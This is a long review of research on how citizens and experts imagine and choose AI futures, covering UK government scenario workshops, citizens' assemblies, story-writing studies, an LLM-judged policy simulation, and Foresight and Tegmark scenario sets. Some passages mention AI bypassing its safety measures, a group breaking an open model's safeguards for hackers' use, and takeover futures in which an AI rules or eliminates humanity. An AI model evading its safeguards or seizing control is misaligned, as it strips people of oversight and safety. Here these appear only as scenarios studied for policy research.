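Workshop participants agreed that safety came first, and they valued constraints mainly as a means to it. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but only after safety measures were in place. The Government Office for Science reported this as a consensus, without counts, and did not compare participants' priorities before and after they read the scenarios, so it is unclear whether the scenarios changed anyone's mind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that survey respondents generally put safety before innovation.

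Participants also found risks easier to imagine than benefits. They feared mass unemployment, more sophisticated crime, and a widening gap between those who profit from AI and those who don't. They expected older people to find retraining especially hard. Medical benefits came to mind most readily, though some participants doubted that the promised gains would materialise. The office acknowledged that writing the scenarios to highlight problems had probably contributed to this focus on risks. The scenarios can't be the whole explanation, because participants voiced more concern than excitement before reading any of them. Some may have brought their images of AI from science fiction.

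The scenarios contained no new policies, but the participants asked for many. They wanted government to monitor companies, especially those driven by profit, to stop employers from making people redundant because of AI, and to use taxes to pay for retraining. One said that government should force businesses to think about consequences because they would not behave responsibly otherwise. These requests are better evidence of the governance people want than the choice between scenarios, but they don't show what form it should take. For example, nobody had to choose between a national regulator and an international one.

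The office acknowledged that it had used a smaller group and less time than it would have liked in order to meet its deadlines. It said two workshops let people get past their first reactions but did not make them "informed citizens", as a full deliberative process would have. The experts it consulted agreed that government would need much larger public deliberation before designing safety rules.

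### What the preference for "AI Disappoints" means

Participants liked "AI Disappoints" because it did not frighten them. One contrasted it with the gloomier scenarios by saying that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Participants thought the main risk was that companies and governments would waste money on AI, and some would accept that waste to avoid the dangers in the other four scenarios.

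Concern for safety does not fully explain the choice. The office gave "AI Disrupts the Workforce" a 5 for safety and "AI Disappoints" a 4, yet participants saw the first mainly as a story of lost jobs and growing inequality. Employment seems to have mattered a great deal, but it had no separate score in the scenarios and was not one of the four factors participants weighed. "AI Disappoints" bundled weak AI with secure jobs, fairly good safety and the highest level of global cooperation in the set, so participants could not choose the secure jobs without the weak AI.

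When they discussed the factors one by one, participants said that they wanted to avoid a future in which AI was too weak to bring meaningful benefits. They then preferred the scenario with the weakest AI. These views are compatible if "AI Disappoints" was the least bad of five futures. Imagine two participants, Ann and Ben, who value three futures as follows:

| | Capable AI, effective regulation | Weak AI | Capable AI, no new regulation |
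|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A policy-off set contains only the last two futures, so both Ann and Ben choose weak AI. If the facilitators add the first future, only Ann switches. She would switch even if she thought regulation had only a 50% chance of working, because 0.5 × 10 = 5 is more than 4. The workshops could not distinguish people like Ann from people like Ben, and a minister deciding whether to regulate AI or hold it back needs to know which group is larger.

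Some participants sounded like Ann and suggested relaxing the constraints in "AI Disappoints" a little to get more benefit from AI. Others wanted development to go slowly, with safety first and greater capability later. Both groups were describing a future that was not among the five scenarios. Facilitators had told everyone that the scenarios were deliberately bleak and that better futures were plausible, and they repeated this during the session. This may have kept people from taking the scenarios as forecasts, but they still had no better scenario to choose.

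Some participants called "AI Disappoints" ideal because it had high safety and high constraints. The constraints in the story come from poor data, persistent accuracy problems and departing investors. Because the workshop's definition of constraints suggests regulation, these participants may have been praising laws that the scenario did not contain.

The wording of the summaries may also have influenced participants' views. In the office's main summary of "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. In the summary printed beside the participants' views, the system may be able to bypass its safety measures, which one participant called "not a risk worth taking". If participants read this version, they rejected something more alarming than the scenario the office scored 4 for safety. The summary of "AI Disappoints" left out most of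 the scenario's bad news. The full scenario includes a brief financial crisis, criminals who use AI against vulnerable people, and worsening online addiction.

The workshops thus support the conclusion that this small group would rather have weak AI than capable AI if government did nothing new. The researchers could have tested whether that preference would hold under effective regulation by writing a second version of "Knife's Edge", with the same technology and a working inspectorate, and showing it alongside "AI Disappoints".

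### A preferred future can expire

In the scenario "AI Disappoints", AI systems in the late 2020s still struggle with complex reasoning and other tasks that take many steps, and they usually need close human oversight. Even in 2030, only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. The Government Office for Science dated its report January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025. By the time it published new scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), real AI systems had already surpassed those in "AI Disappoints".

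The new report cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete on their own. In March 2024, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around 4 minutes. By February 2026, this had risen to 12 hours, 180 times as long. The office cautions that such results do not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work, but also states that AI already surpasses experts in certain domains. AI use is no longer low either, since ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

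The Government Office for Science therefore had to redefine its scale. A score of 1 for capability in 2030 now means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. If participants in new workshops using these scenarios again preferred the lowest score, they would be supporting a different future from the one earlier participants preferred.

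The closest successor to "AI Disappoints" is "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028, but by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and performs like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. Job losses remain limited to junior and routine roles and a few sectors, and defensive uses of AI generally keep up with attacks. Any of the 32 participants who liked "AI Disappoints" because they wanted to keep their jobs might accept "Slow Burn", but those who wanted weak AI can no longer get it by waiting for progress to stop. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) still treats a stall as plausible, but a stall would leave the world with the AI it already has.

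Going back would mean withdrawing systems that people already use, which is sometimes impossible. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example in "Plateau", where progress slows in 2026. In the good ending, a last enormous training run achieves little and society has time to adapt. In the bad ending, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research group breaks its safeguards. Hackers use the altered copies to attack businesses and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, but they cannot recall the copies already online. A person who chooses "Plateau" is therefore relying on the slowdown to last. In "Slow Burn", too, slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

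The new British set also includes "Augmented Growth", which resembles the sixth future that participants had tried to describe. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment remains stable, and allied countries share safety standards for the most capable systems. It scores 5 for both security and global cooperation. However, it is still policy-off for Britain, and states agree to cooperate only after dangerous incidents. The office now also scores job losses separately from adoption, which would make it easier to see how much job losses influence people's choices.

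Some of citizens' judgements stay useful for longer than a choice between scenarios. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. If the British participants had said how large a medical benefit would justify a given risk of job losses, ministers could still apply that judgement to the AI of 2026.

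### Scenarios in which governance varies

The OECD's 2024 scenarios vary global AI governance, which the British set held fixed. The OECD constructed four futures from two dimensions, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the future the OECD called "ideal", the global system achieves both, and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In the two "suboptimal" futures it pursues one at the expense of the other, and in the "worst-case" future it achieves neither.

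Nearly everyone who cares about both dimensions would choose the first, with or without its label, so the useful comparison is between the two middle futures. In one, for instance, a few closely supervised companies might prevent accidents but leave poorer countries with little access, while in the other, AI might be widely available but misused. A choice between these would show which goal people would sacrifice, but not which institution they wanted, because the dimensions describe a regime's priorities, and a treaty body or a group of national regulators could pursue either.

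The OECD used these scenarios to structure a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024, where governments discussed them with business and trade union bodies (OECD, 2024). It did not write them for a public vote. The talks took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the OECD (2025), the scenarios developed by its Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input. At a meeting of that group in June 2024, one expert had asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically and other things stay the same, to isolate the effects of particular changes (OECD, 2024). Such futures would also suit citizens' workshops, because they would bundle fewer changes together.

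### Larger citizens' panels

Larger deliberations in 2025 gave citizens more time than the British workshops or had better comparison groups, but did not ask citizens to choose between rival governance futures. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss proposals in Colorado's law on consumer AI. The law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, rather than generative AI. Unlike the British workshops, the study used control groups to separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. But the participants judged parts of a single law, and support for one provision does not show what kind of AI future a person wants.

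In a Swiss assembly, citizens wrote the proposals themselves. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with 20 proposals from a panel of 40. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the organisers chose the panel from survey respondents who had expressed interest, and balanced it by canton, age, education and political interest. The panel met over two weekends in November 2025. This design avoids limiting citizens to options that may leave out what they want, but it also means the panel never compared its proposals with a fully described alternative.

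Some people are now calling for assemblies with a broader remit. The University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for a day, and the resulting recommendations included a citizens' assembly on AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its organisers would have to write options that will still be possible when the assembly reports.

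## Participants writing the futures themselves

Participants in the British workshops kept describing a sixth future that the officials had not written. Other researchers avoid this problem by having participants write the future themselves. They give people a topic, a date and some background, then read the texts for what the writers hope for, fear and want done. Because participants don't choose from a list, no option can be missing. But a story rarely shows how strongly its author wants anything, so the researchers have to interpret it.

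### Writing and coding a future

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Northwestern University have used this method in a series of studies. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked Americans to write short stories about personal chatbots and their effects, good or bad. The briefing explained what chatbots can do and where they fail, and defined a scenario as a piece of fiction with a time and place, characters who want something, and a plot that leads to some effect. Participants had to write at least 1,000 characters and could not paste text in. They then explained, in at least 50 words, why these effects mattered to them and how they related to their idea of a good society. The task took about 45 minutes on average.

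The researchers recruited 135 people. Fifteen wrote about something other than chatbots, and 14 withdrew after the researchers told them a detector had flagged their stories as probably AI-written. That left 106 participants. The researchers read the stories without a fixed list of effects, marked each passage that described an effect, compared the passages and grouped them into themes. They then counted the stories that contained each kind of effect.

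| Effects of chatbots | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories | 5 stories |
| Undesirable | 40 stories | 26 stories |

The numbers add up to more than 106 because one story can contain several kinds of effect. Suppose someone writes about a nurse whose chatbot saves her an hour a day, and whose hospital then lays off a third of its staff. A coder would record a benefit to an individual and a harm to society, but could not tell whether the writer would give up the hour to save the jobs.

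The writers hoped mostly for help in private life, with chatbots keeping lonely people company, planning diets and speeding up work. Their fears extended more often to mass unemployment, misinformation and the power of a few companies. Only two stories were set in politics, so the collection contains little about how people want chatbots governed.

The counts also mix what people want with what they expect. Kieslich and colleagues asked for creative, believable and plausible stories, and promised writers an extra $2 if their story ranked in the top tenth. A writer who wanted publicly owned chatbots but thought them unlikely had a reason to write about something else. The follow-up question about values helps to interpret the effects a writer chose, but it can't show which futures the writer left out.

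### A proposed law inside the writers' own stories

The same three researchers had also used the method in August and September 2023 to study generative AI in the news. They recruited equal numbers of news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers, all living in EU countries, and analysed 119 stories. After writing, respondents said what could reduce the risks in their story and who should be responsible for doing it.

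Respondents then read that the draft of the EU's AI Act would require anyone who used generative AI to create content to disclose this clearly, for instance with a label. They explained whether this duty would change their story. Depending on the group, between 34 and 44 per cent expected it to be highly effective, usually because readers would recognise fake news. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29 per cent expecting no effect, compared with 18 per cent of developers and 15 per cent of news consumers. Some respondents compared the labels to warnings on cigarette packets, which people get used to. Others pointed out that anyone spreading fake news on purpose would ignore the law.

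An ordinary poll question about labelling would probably have missed these objections. Respondents had to apply the rule to a chain of events they had just worked out, and many noticed where it would fail. But the question was about what the duty would achieve, and someone may expect labels to achieve little and still want them because they think readers have a right to know what they are reading. Most respondents reportedly welcomed the duty, but the categories the researchers used measure how effective people thought it would be.

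### Pairs of an actor and an action

A minister can't easily use a hundred short stories. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked for shorter "stakeholder–action pairs", each consisting of someone who could prevent a harm and what they should do. One example is "Schools should teach digital literacy."

In this study, the researchers had GPT-4 write the stories instead of the participants, because people's own stories tended to mix several harms. Forty Americans each read three stories and proposed four pairs of an actor and an action for each story. The researchers merged similar proposals and removed those that no policy could bring about, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. This left 228 pairs for ten harms, with 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action.

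Another 86 people rated how much they agreed with each proposal and gave it a low, medium or high priority. The actors people thought of most often differed from those whose tasks they most wanted done.

| Actor | Share of all 228 proposals | Share of the top five proposals for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
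| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Each pair combines an actor with an action, which makes it hard to tell whether Americans object to government dealing with these harms. Participants assigned banning AI in whole industries and punishing people who misuse it only to government, and proposals to ban or limit something consistently ranked near the bottom. Raters may have disliked the bans without objecting to government itself. Education allows a better comparison because participants had proposed it as a task for many different actors, and raters clearly preferred schools to do it.

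Raters were also generous. Their average agreement was 5.65 out of 7, and they gave high priority to 48 per cent of the items. They didn't have to give up one measure to get another, so the low scores for bans are more informative than the high scores for fact-checking. However, Barnett and colleagues suspect that Europeans would have been less reluctant to regulate.

### A language model as judge

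Governments usually adopt several measures together, and the 31 that people had proposed against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to search through combinations of measures against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media.

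For each combination, a model rewrote three stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model then rated the old and new versions, on scales from 1 to 5, for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The researchers scored the combination with a formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, weighted 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for the number of people affected. C is the total cost of the measures, which the four researchers estimated themselves. D is how much the public wants the measures, calculated from human ratings of agreement and priority like those in the 2025 study. A policymaker can set the three weights α, β and γ to decide how much each component counts. A genetic algorithm then searched for high-scoring combinations by recombining the best candidates and making small random changes to them.

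When all three criteria had equal weight, the best combinations contained only one or two measures. When only the reduction in harm counted, they contained 11 on average, and the researchers considered some of these illegal or technically impossible, such as a law against using AI to misrepresent facts.

Because D is an average, it also favours short lists. One measure, that news publishers should be open about any use of AI in stories, scored 19.74 out of 21. Another, that social media companies should give users more control over their feeds, scored 14.66. Together they score only 17.2, less than the first alone. A person who wants both measures would presumably rather have both, but the raters judged each measure only on its own.

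To check the model's ratings, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 18 stories, six each. The model's ratings matched people's fairly closely, with correlations of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are presumably with the average rating from about 36 people per story. Individuals agreed much less with one another. In a larger set of 234 stories, each with six or seven raters, agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model can predict the average without matching anyone's opinion, as when half the raters give a harm a 1, the other half give it a 5, and the model answers 3.

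The model estimated how bad people would find a situation, and even a perfect estimate would not show what they want done about it. The model also rewrote the stories, so its rewriting determined how well each measure worked before it rated the outcome. In the formula, only D records what people want enacted, and those ratings came from people.

Someone could train a model to predict those ratings too. Its forecasts would be useful to the extent that researchers had checked them against people's real answers. No such answers exist for an institution that nobody has been asked about, and a forecast based on opinions about existing institutions could easily be wrong. Barnett and colleagues reject simulated public opinion as baseline data and recommend their method only for finding options that people should then examine.

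### From risks to a goal

The Technical University of Munich has organised discussions in which groups work out a desirable future together. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussions on generative AI held in Nigeria (30 participants), Japan (23) and Germany (23) in July and August 2024. Participants met for six hours, or three and a half in Japan, mostly in groups of four to seven.

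After trying some AI tools, each group chose education, public services or the arts, and received a question such as "What if genAI systems were established in public service contexts?" It wrote down the direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on for up to four rounds. Facilitators added cards describing known risks. The group voted on which consequences most deserved discussion and rated how likely and serious each was.

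It then set a goal to preserve the benefits and limit the harms. It listed who would gain, who might lose, who was responsible and what might get in the way. Finally, it used backcasting to find measures that would lead to the goal. This order lets readers trace a measure back to the risk it is meant to reduce, which they can't do with a list of popular policies.

All 14 groups included generative AI in their desirable future, although the organisers had told them they could leave it out. They wanted it to make knowledge, public services or art accessible to everyone, and the measures they proposed included AI education, regulation and better infrastructure. Their agreement is weak evidence that the public wants generative AI, because the opening question was worded as if it were already in place and the participants were volunteers who already viewed AI fairly favourably.

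Participants also filled in a questionnaire on which institutions they would most trust to make AI safe. An international AI safety institute run by experts came first in Germany (74 per cent) and Japan (70 per cent). In Nigeria 55 per cent chose it, but 72 per cent chose the companies that develop AI. Although Nigerian participants generally had very little trust in their government, 52 per cent chose it as an institution they would trust with AI, the same share as in Germany. General trust in an institution is therefore a poor guide to whether people want it to do a particular job.

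*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, summarises the whole series, which also covered India, Mexico and Bolivia and included discussions of face recognition and related technologies. It reports 284 participants, while Hohendanner and colleagues report 288. More than nine in ten respondents wanted legally binding rules, and some of them wanted voluntary rules as well. The most trusted institution varied with the technology. Participants who had discussed face recognition favoured the international institute, while an independent regulator was especially popular among those who had discussed generative AI.

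*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, addresses the assumption in the Munich question by asking people to imagine first that someone develops a use of AI and then that nobody does. The 295 participants proposed uses, thought through the harms and benefits in both cases, and then chose whether developers should go ahead. The effects they expected from *not* developing a use significantly predicted their choice. For example, someone who imagines an AI that detects cancer may worry about false alarms but still want it after picturing the patients whose tumours doctors would otherwise miss.

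The same step would be useful for governance. A person asked about a licensing agency could describe the world with the agency and the world without it before saying whether they want it. Their descriptions would also show what they thought the alternative was, which polls usually leave respondents to guess. Mun and colleagues asked about uses of AI, however, and a person who wants a use developed may want it under strict public control or no public control.

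### Who decides what goes into the story

Researchers often describe scenario studies as participatory even when the participants write nothing. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviews 59 papers that computer scientists published on emerging technologies between January 2015 and January 2025, and sorts them by how much power participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted people, for instance by having them rank or comment on finished scenarios. Experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21. In another 13, participants could change what the researchers had written. Three papers involved only their authors. In the other 22, participants helped create the scenarios or had at least an equal say in the whole project.

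The Amsterdam story-writers were free to decide what happened in their stories, but the researchers chose the technology, wrote the briefing, defined the themes and decided what to publish. The respondents who proposed stakeholder–action pairs had less freedom, because they were reacting to a future that a model had already written.

Small changes to the task can affect what people write. None of the news stories mentioned the environmental harm from AI, and the researchers point out that their instructions had directed attention to the media. A topic may be missing from free writing because people don't care about it, didn't think of it, or thought it was off the subject. A fixed list of options at least ensures that everyone has considered the same things.

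### Why bad futures come more easily

Participants in the British workshops found risks easier to imagine than benefits, and a study from Budapest suggests one reason. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024–25. None studied science or technology. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The separate questions kept hopes apart from forecasts, which the chatbot stories had mixed.

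The students described bad futures vividly and often borrowed them from films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it, and some knew *The Terminator* only from jokes and memes. Most did not expect these bad futures to happen, or placed them one or two centuries away. Their good futures were brief and close to the present, such as better healthcare, voice-controlled homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

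The chatbot study partly fits this account. Its participants could choose whether to describe something good or bad, and they imagined good effects on individuals slightly more often than bad ones. Gloomy stories outnumbered hopeful ones only at the level of society, by 26 to five. Perhaps people can easily imagine a convenient gadget in their own home but have few models for a society that governs AI well. If so, the lack of attractive institutions in their stories is weak evidence of whether they would want one that somebody else described.

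Interviews can't establish that science fiction causes the gap. It may be easier to describe one thing going wrong than a whole society working well, and several students pointed out that films need conflict. A researcher could test the science fiction explanation by giving a random half of the participants a detailed, hopeful story before they write. If their good futures are richer than the other half's in ways the story did not suggest, a shortage of examples was probably part of the problem. If they only copy the story's institutions, the researcher has learned little about what they want.

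Vicsek and Pinter propose backcasting as a remedy, because people can't do it without describing a desirable future. They also want the results to reach schools, the media and policymakers, so that more people have hopeful images to draw on. Their main example is an exercise with AI experts, who imagined AI closely tied to well-being, nature and justice. The Munich dialogues offer some evidence that the method also works with laypeople. Every group produced a positive goal, and German groups went beyond convenience, speculating that knowledge would become a public good and that art would become more democratic. But the groups had hours of discussion, a facilitator and sentences to complete, so it is hard to say how much the backcasting contributed.

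### New institutions or new tasks for old ones

Free writing is useful for revealing actors and concerns that a short list of options would leave out. Participants gave responsibilities to schools, trade unions and public health officials, which debates about AI law often overlook. One proposal was that unions should force employers to treat workers fairly when AI replaces them. Polish participants connected AI with Russia's war against Ukraine. In Nigeria, all five groups called for people to use generative AI more, partly to make up for a lack of other resources. No group in Germany or Japan did so.

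Participants proposed new institutions much less often. In the study of stakeholder–action pairs, all 12 kinds of actor already exist, and participants mostly asked them to do more of what they already do, such as publishers checking facts, schools teaching and governments punishing. But one developer in the European news survey wanted an organisation of companies and civil society groups that would set standards for AI, and other respondents suggested an independent oversight body or limiting access to generative AI to vetted staff. An American proposed requiring newsrooms to have a licence to use AI. A Nigerian group wanted a new AI sub-department in the Ministry of Education to help draft rules for schools.

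Even these ideas mostly adapt a familiar form, such as a standards body, a licence or a department, to a new subject. The international safety institute that had strong support in Germany and Japan was an option on the organisers' questionnaire, and is not among the six groups of measures that participants devised. People may therefore support an institution they would not have thought of themselves. That support is worth investigating, but it depends on somebody else's description, so it has the same problems as other preferences that people form while answering questions.

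The studies don't show whether laypeople can invent institutions, because they gave participants little reason to try. To collect stakeholder–action pairs, the researchers asked which people, organisations or entities "in real life" could act, which points towards existing ones. They then merged detailed answers into broad categories, so that "Congress" became "Government", which could also have hidden a proposal for an unusual new agency. A better test would randomly assign half of the participants to say who should act, and the other half to design a body that does not exist yet and decide what powers it should have.

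## Guiding images of a desirable AI future, and votes among them

When people write stories about the future, a researcher still has to work out what the writers want. In Leitbild analysis, the analyst tries to reconstruct a group's implicit guiding image from less promising material, such as experts' survey remarks. Other projects show readers a finished picture and ask whether they want it. Both approaches have produced images of a good future with AI, but it is often hard to tell who wants them.

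### Assembling an image from experts' comments

The education researcher Gerhard de Haan and his colleagues in Berlin designed Leitbild analysis for interviews. They assumed that a guiding image depends on trust within a group, on emotion and on metaphor, so an analyst should find traces of all three in what the members say. Daniel tried the method on comments that other researchers had collected for a different purpose, in the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer (RIBRI) project. In 2017 and 2018, three institutes in Germany, Romania and Finland carried out this project for the European Commission, studying 100 possible breakthroughs. Technologies related to AI ranked highest, and Daniel wanted to know whether the experts shared a guiding image that could explain this.

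The RIBRI team had asked experts how likely each technology was to reach the market or significant use by 2038, and how strong Europe was in research on it. The experts gave scores from 0 to 5 and added comments. Daniel took the 345 comments on 21 technologies. Only 69 were about the item called "artificial intelligence". The rest were about things like driverless vehicles, chatbots, precision farming and cameras that can sort waste by the light it reflects.

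Daniel sorted passages from the comments into six categories: wishes and judgements of what was feasible, signs of emotion, stories that hold the group together, metaphors, shared beliefs and tasks, and things the experts distanced themselves from. Sarcasm about "idiotic and useless gadgets", for example, counted as a sign of emotion. Within each category, Daniel grouped the passages by theme and condensed them into short texts called modules. Most of the metaphors, for instance, presented technology as a path on which researchers step or leap forwards and sometimes fall back. Daniel found none in which the path forked or changed direction.

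Daniel then had to combine the modules into whole images. De Haan's version uses statistics on the interviews to find themes that belong together, but Daniel's data did not suit that, so Daniel rated how well each theme fitted each of the others, from 1 (they exclude each other) to 5 (each strongly supports the other). Scenario-building software then searched the 3,840 possible "paths", or combinations of themes from the different categories, for the most consistent ones. It allowed at most 5 per cent of the ratings in a path to be 1s and at most 10 per cent to be 2s. A path of six themes contains 15 pairs, so these limits would rule out any 1s and allow only one 2.

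Three paths came out, and Daniel wrote each one up as a guiding image:

- "Great responsibility": Europe has strong researchers and AI has enormous potential, but people could misuse it, so researchers must foresee side effects and keep the technology under control.
- "Solving human-made problems": AI helps to protect the environment and keep society stable, provided that European researchers cooperate more and take more risks.
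- "Revolution of European science": flexible, well-funded and interdisciplinary research brings great technical progress, once Europe has cut the bureaucracy that slows it down.

Nobody had asked the experts what they wanted. Daniel found judgements of feasibility easy to identify but wishes much harder, and therefore coded wishes on the assumption that researchers in Europe want technical progress and a leading position for Europe. This assumption may well be true, but it means the analysis can't be used as evidence that the experts want a strong European AI industry, especially as one of the two survey questions was about Europe's strength.

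An image may also combine hopes that no single person holds together. Suppose one expert hopes that AI will reduce pollution, another worries about terrorists and a third compares research to a road. If these themes fit together well, the software can put them into one image, even though each expert mentioned only one. Daniel had separated the comments from the people who wrote them, so we can't tell how many experts, if any, share a given image. The images are best treated as hypotheses about what this group might want, and Daniel suggests taking them back to the experts for discussion.

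Daniel also noticed that the three images hardly conflict. Either the experts agreed, or the images "only scratch the surface". On governance, the second explanation seems more likely. One expert wrote that progress "should be kept under control", another that "governments are always behind", and a third expected legislation on driverless cars to be a problem. All three could support an image of responsible AI and still disagree about whether a public agency or the researchers should control AI progress.

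### Two futures for 2035

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, took the opposite approach and gave readers finished scenarios. Its *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025, contains two scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. Erkers, who runs the institute's Existential Hope programme, announced the project on a forum under the name elteerkers in *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI* (2025).

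In the "Tool AI" scenario, developers build powerful systems that people can control, many of them for a single purpose. The systems speed up science and other work but have limited ability to pursue goals on their own. This approach is meant to give society many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, without building it. New national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens.

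The other scenario is called "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, many communities and organisations develop technology quickly but give priority to whatever makes society harder to attack or disrupt. Neighbourhoods own solar panels and batteries that earn money by stabilising the main electricity grid and can run alone when it fails. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists combine university posts with open-source projects and with prediction markets, where people bet on which results will hold up. Petrini and Erkers also included drawbacks. In the d/acc world, for example, only rich communities can afford several days of backup power.

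Visitors to the project's front page are asked which of the two futures they would most want to help bring about. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents the two as alternatives to the default race towards AGI, and includes a discussion of combining them. The choice on the front page is narrow, because it has no option for people who prefer the race or a treaty, and those who pick Tool AI may also want parts of the other future, such as the neighbourhood batteries.

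Twenty-six people, thirteen for each scenario, contributed through interviews and comments on drafts. They came from fields such as AI safety, economics and decentralised computing. Foresight Institute describes them as "leading voices", but they were not a statistical sample of experts. The d/acc group included Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had coined the term "d/acc", and two people from the Foresight Institute. The Tool AI group included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, who had already argued for keeping AI a tool. It makes sense to consult such people about how a future might work, but their approval of it is less informative because some of them had helped to invent it.

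The institute says that the scenarios are neither predictions nor endorsements by the contributors, and that it did not mean to prescribe a preferred outcome. The Future of Life Institute was less careful with this distinction in *Envisioning positive futures with technology*, which lists the project as an exploration of "positive futures with AI".

### The same text as an option and a forecast

The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, to turn key milestones in both scenarios into forecasting questions. The institute offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments. That competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. A visitor can therefore say on one page that they want the Tool AI future and on another that its milestones are unlikely to happen.

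The forecasts could show where a popular future is likely to fail. If a pathway has four milestones, and each has a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing the pathway is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or only about 13 per cent. If forecasters gave one milestone only a 10 per cent chance, supporters of that future would know where to put their effort.

The weakness is that the forecasts and the preferences come from different people. Forecasters on Metaculus give probabilities, and the prize was for insight, so nobody had to record what they wanted. Even readers outside Metaculus tended to discuss feasibility. One reader, responding to the d/acc scenario point by point, objected that batteries that last for days are still far too expensive and that growing food indoors under artificial light is inefficient.

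An earlier project with the same name used forecasts to pursue a goal that was already settled. In 2023, according to *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, professional forecasters and subject experts combined several plausible scenarios with probabilities to find the policies that would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people intend. The 2025 scenarios, by contrast, differ in what they offer, so probabilities can't settle the choice between them.

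### Twelve futures and who is in charge

A much larger vote on AI futures began in 2017, when the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Life 3.0*. Tegmark argued that people should ask what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen, as if the future were fixed. The book describes twelve futures that might follow over the coming millennia, with or without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Readers and anyone else who found the survey website could say which they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reported the answers of the first 14,866 people.

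The table sorts the book's futures by who holds control, which is their most important difference for governance. It uses the one-line descriptions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

| Who holds control | Future | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | Benevolent Dictator | The AI enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good |
| An AI | Protector God | The AI makes people happy while hiding so well that many doubt it exists |
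| An AI | Zookeeper | The AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| An AI, on one matter only | Gatekeeper | The AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can |
| AIs that have replaced humans | Conquerors | The AI gets rid of humanity |
| AIs that have replaced humans | Descendants | Humans die out, proud of their successors |
| Humans, over a superintelligence | Enslaved God | Humans confine the AI and use its inventions for good or ill |
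| No single ruler | Libertarian Utopia | Humans and superintelligences coexist under property rights |
| No single ruler | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans and human–machine hybrids coexist without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Humans, without superintelligence | 1984 | A surveillance state bans some AI research |
| Humans, without superintelligence | Reversion | Society gives up modern technology, in the style of the Amish |
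| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means |

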